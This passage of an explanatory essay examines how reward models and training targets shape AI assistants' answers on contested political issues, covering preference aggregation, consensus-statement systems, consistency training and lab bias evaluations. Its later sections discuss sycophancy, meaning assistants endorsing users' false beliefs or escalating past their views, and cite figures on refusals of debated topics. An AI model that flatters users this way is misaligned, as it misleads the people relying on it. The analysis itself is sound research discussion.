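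Using the bottom 1 per cent could also give a tiny group a veto. If 98 per cent of directional raters were at +1 and 2 per cent at −1, a model that recovered both peaks would still favour the balanced answer. The normal-curve version would favour the firm one, because it smooths the small group into the tail of a single curve. The choice between the two versions would therefore determine whether the assistant takes a side.

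The table also relies on more information than comparisons provide. Suppose raters prefer the firm answer to the balanced one by 60 to 40. Perhaps 60 per cent of them would give the firm answer a 5 and the rest a 1, while everyone would give the balanced answer a 3. Or perhaps everyone would give the firm answer a 3, and raters would be split over the balanced one. Both explanations fit the result equally well. Comparisons with other answers help, but the training formula treats the scores of two answers as independent, as though they came from different raters.

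*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops a similar model that assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale, and reports accuracy gains of 2.9 to 7.4 per cent on general benchmarks. The model can represent a split in opinion as two peaks in these probabilities, but the benchmarks test whether it picks the preferred answer, not whether the peaks correspond to real groups of people.

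### What comparisons can't reveal about groups

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous comparisons reveal only the average preference, not how much raters persistently differ or how many would rather not choose. Suppose raters split evenly between the mild and firm answers. The data would be the same whether half were committed to each answer, everyone chose at random, or nobody had a preference and the interface made them pick one.

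Asking the same rater twice helps separate persistent disagreement between people from noise in their answers. If raters split 60 to 40 on a pair of answers, two different raters will disagree 48 per cent of the time. Nobody will contradict themselves if the disagreement is entirely between people, but if it is entirely noise, people will contradict themselves 48 per cent of the time too. Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement as the variance between raters in their average choice, and show that it is exactly half the gap between the two rates. A developer also needs to let people abstain, which reveals how many have no preference. So far, the evidence that the estimates work comes from synthetic data.

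Even with both, a rater's scoring rule remains hidden. A proximity rater with strong views and a directional rater with mild views both choose the firm answer over the mild one every time, so both are counted as persistently disagreeing with the raters who prefer the mild answer.

Identifying the groups themselves is harder still, and Raheja and Pochhi say that it takes rankings of three or more answers. For example, half the raters in a divided pool might rank three answers firm, mild, balanced and the other half might rank them in reverse, while raters in another pool rank them at random. Every pair of answers splits 50 to 50 in both pools, but the full rankings distinguish the pools because the mild answer always comes second in the divided pool and only a third of the time in the random one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related result by Chidambaram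 and co-authors, who argue for feedback with three options when groups differ systematically. It also describes methods that alternate between guessing which group each rater belongs to and training a policy for each group.

PAL learns positions from pairwise comparisons, but this is consistent with these results because its data identify who made each comparison and include many from the same person. In tests on simulated people with different interests, Chen and colleagues used between 75 and 1,000 questions per user. They also found that learning separate preferences from too few examples could make predictions worse.

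Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that when groups differ but everyone gets the same assistant, a developer should aim for the highest average reward across groups. They prove that under mild conditions a rule for combining the groups' rewards has to be a weighted sum, which excludes maximising the reward of the least satisfied group. This is because comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to a constant, so they can't show which group is less satisfied. Ratings could show this if people use the scale in the same way, so a target like maximum equal approval needs ratings.

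They also show that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the ranking by average reward when raters make random errors, which extends a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues. Knowing which pairs of judgments came from the same person allows a partial correction. If every group judges every pair, one method gets the average right, but it can use only the cases where all the groups agree.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a developer can work out the average of two groups' reward gaps using only the cases where their raters agree. Suppose supporters of licensing choose the firm answer over the balanced one 73 per cent of the time, and opponents do so 5 per cent of the time. If one person from each group judges the pair, both choose the firm answer in 3.65 per cent of cases and both choose the balanced one in 25.65 per cent. The logarithm of the ratio between these figures is −1.95, which is the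 sum of the two groups' reward gaps, +0.99 and −2.94. Half the sum is the average gap, and because it is negative, the balanced answer wins. But the developer has to discard the other 71 per cent of the data, and this share grows as the groups disagree more. Shirali and colleagues prove that no direct method of this kind can use the discarded data. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each group.

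One of their examples is meant to show that ordinary training promotes mediocrity. One group scores a short, medium and long summary 0, 1 and 4, another scores them 4, 1 and 0, and a third, which slightly prefers the medium one, scores them 0, 1 and 0. The medium summary gets the highest Borda count but the lowest average score.

With the three answers taken as against licensing, balanced and for licensing, this is a warning about balance only if partisans get very little from the middle answer. If partisans scored by direction, they would give the answers 0, 2 and 4, from least to most favored. If they scored by squared distance, they would give 0, 3 and 4. In both cases the middle answer would also have the highest average. The worry therefore applies mainly to raters who reject any departure from their own position, like the people in Jenke's survey who saw an issue in moral terms.

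Nor does recovering the average reward guarantee moderation, since with directional raters it still favours the firmest answer on one side.

### Statements for a whole group

Two Google DeepMind projects trained models on people's ratings of statements about contested issues. For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker and colleagues asked people in Britain to write their opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A 70-billion-parameter language model then drafted statements that everyone in a small group might accept, and the group's members rated the drafts for agreement and quality.

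The researchers used these ratings to train a reward model that predicts how a particular person would score a particular statement. The model takes the person's written opinion as an input, which serves as something like an ideal point expressed in words. The system drafts several statements, predicts every member's score for each and combines the predictions. The researchers tried different ways of doing this, including some that give extra weight to the least satisfied members. People preferred the resulting statements to those from a prompted model more than 70 per cent of the time, and to the best human-written opinion more than 65 per cent of the time. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to dissent.

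The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), adds a round of criticism. Group members write their opinions, the system drafts statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system then picks a winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that selects the statement that would beat every other one head-to-head, if there is one. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Participants' own views also often moved closer together.

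Both reward models can learn either scoring rule, because they predict scores from text without a fixed formula. The scoring rule still affects the result when the system combines the predictions. In a group of five, for example, three members might be at +1 and two at −1. The Schulze method, like any Condorcet-consistent voting method, then selects the statement closest to +1 if members score by proximity, and the majority's firmest statement if they score by direction. If the system instead gives all the weight to the least satisfied member, the result is 0 under both scoring rules.

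These groups probably lean towards proximity, because people are saying whether they agree with a statement that speaks for them. Drasgow and colleagues recommend ideal-point models for a similar task. The ratings may not apply to ordinary answers, because a rater who wouldn't sign an uncompromising case for licensing might still enjoy reading one from an assistant.

The Habermas Machine also doesn't check facts or keep a discussion on topic, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge. Group members never speak to one another, which makes the name odd, since Jürgen Habermas's theory is about people giving each other reasons. One group of five may accept a statement that the next five reject. An assistant with millions of users can't write a new compromise for each small group, so a developer would have to choose whose agreement counts.

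### Balance as a fixed target

A developer can choose an ideal point instead of inferring anyone's. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, with AI judges in place of human raters. Half of the 1,000 training prompts were open requests such as "Tell me about" a controversial topic. For each of these topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two answers, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. A judge then placed Qwen3-14B's answer between these two on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 as balanced.

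An assistant could score 3 by saying nothing, so the judge also rates how much substance the answer has, and training multiplies the two rewards.

| Judge's placement | No real evaluation | Empty conclusion | Genuine conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (3) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Some slant (2 or 4) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strong slant (1 or 5) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A somewhat slanted answer that reaches a conclusion therefore scores higher than a balanced one that ends by calling the issue complex. Within each column, the closer an answer is to the judge's midpoint, the higher its reward.

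The other 500 prompts asked the model to say how good or bad one side's position, policy or leading figure is. Here the reward penalises refusals and two-sided answers, so the ideal stance moves to the side the user requested, though not all the way to the extreme. An answer can't get the top mark if it uses hyperbole or fails to acknowledge strong opposing arguments.

To test the result, Phan and colleagues gave models matching requests about 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. GPT-5.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair used similar rhetoric, and whether each answer did what the user asked. Training raised the rhetoric score from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent and the score for doing what the user asked from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best commercial model on both, scored 47.4 and 87.6 per cent. With three other AI judges, the trained model's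 rhetoric score ranged from 45 to 60 per cent, but each judge still gave it the highest average of the two scores.

No human raters took part, so the results can't show whether people on both sides would find the answers fair. The midpoint also shifts towards whichever of the two slanted examples is more extreme. Phan and colleagues checked several models as sources of examples and found that 55 per cent of GPT-5.5's pairs were hard to tell apart. An assistant can also learn to write more evenly and still prefer one party's policies. On a separate test of policy preferences, training moved the model from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5.

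The guard against fence-sitting may be too strict for questions of value. PARETO's balanced answers gave each side a paragraph and closed neutrally, which the judge would probably mark as an empty conclusion, worth 4 points out of 12. Yet people on both sides gave those answers high approval, and it isn't obvious what a genuine but balanced verdict on abortion would be.

If users score answers by which side the answers take, they will like a balanced assistant less than one that takes their side, however good its training. Training toward a fixed target keeps this preference from influencing the assistant, because the reward doesn't use user ratings.

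### Penalising agreement with the user

A balanced answer to an open question doesn't guarantee that the assistant will hold steady once the user has revealed a view. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses the user's false belief. They choose the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

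Here m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among the base policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among its other answers. The resulting policy is the closest to ordinary RLHF of all policies that agree no more often than the base policy does.

In the earlier example with a rare, charming answer, the base policy agreed 20 per cent of the time. At β = 0.2, training reduces agreement by itself, so the penalty λ is zero. At β = 1 and β = 2, λ is 0.85 and 1.85 respectively, and agreement stays at exactly 20 per cent. Because the penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, it doesn't stop the charming one from displacing the others. At β = 1, the charming answer's share of agreeing answers rises from 10 to 86 per cent. An assistant that was already sycophantic before this stage also remains just as sycophantic.

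Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty but don't test it. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The main practical difficulty is detecting agreement reliably, because a neutral answer is hard to tell from a soft endorsement, and training will reinforce answers that benefit from the detector's consistent mistakes.

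The penalty applies only where the user is wrong, so it doesn't cover a hunter who dislikes licensing. A developer could extend it to contested issues, but a flat penalty would suit a proximity reward better than a reward that rises with how firmly an answer takes the user's side. Under the rising reward, every agreeing answer loses the same amount, so the firmest one still scores best among them. The developer would need a penalty that grows with firmness to cancel the advantage of firmer answers. Under a proximity reward, a flat penalty only makes agreeing answers rarer, and those that remain are still concentrated around the user's position.

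### What the laboratories aim for

Anthropic's public instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 combine several of these targets. When asked, Claude should make the best case for a position, present it as the case its defenders would make, and end with opposing perspectives or factual disputes. It should be cautious about giving its own opinion on live political questions and can offer a fair overview instead. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company said it also uses reinforcement learning to reward character traits, including answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

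Phan and colleagues tested the instructions by adding them to requests sent to Claude. The score for even rhetoric rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent, while the score for doing what the user asked fell from 64.3 to 52.4. They conclude that prompting can't replace training. But their judge marks down answers that discuss opposing views at length, and the instructions explicitly call for opposing views, so some of the fall reflects different standards for a helpful answer.

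Anthropic's test pairs requests from opposing sides and checks whether the model treats them alike. On this test, Phan and colleagues report 90 per cent for both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 53 per cent for Grok 4.3 and 98 per cent for their trained model. Equal treatment differs from balance, because an assistant that argued as firmly as possible for whichever side each user requested could score very well. The test therefore needs to be used alongside one that measures sycophancy.

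In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI scores single answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, escalating it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering the sides unequally and refusing without good reason. Escalation is the most relevant here, because an assistant trained on a directional reward for agreeing with users would go past a moderate user's position. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted the model to be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. It reported that refusals on debated topics had fallen from 7 per cent with Llama 3.3 to below 2 per cent, but a lower refusal rate doesn't show what stance the new answers take.

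All these targets need someone to decide what counts as neutral. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can do so without bias, because the judgment depends on who makes it, and slant enters through the training data, the algorithms and the way people use the system. They add that full neutrality isn't always desirable, but conclude that developers should approximate it, and propose eight techniques for doing so. The techniques for single answers include refusing, avoiding the contested part, setting out a range of reasonable views, and being open about a slant. Others apply to a whole system, or to the range of systems available, where people could choose among assistants with different leanings.

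The objection applies most strongly to methods that fix the midpoint in advance. Phan and colleagues' midpoint comes from two answers by Gemini, and different examples would give a different midpoint. Methods based on raters' ideal points don't need a neutral point, but the same problem arises in the choice of raters. A developer can at least publish that choice and test how much the assistant's answers change with different raters or examples.
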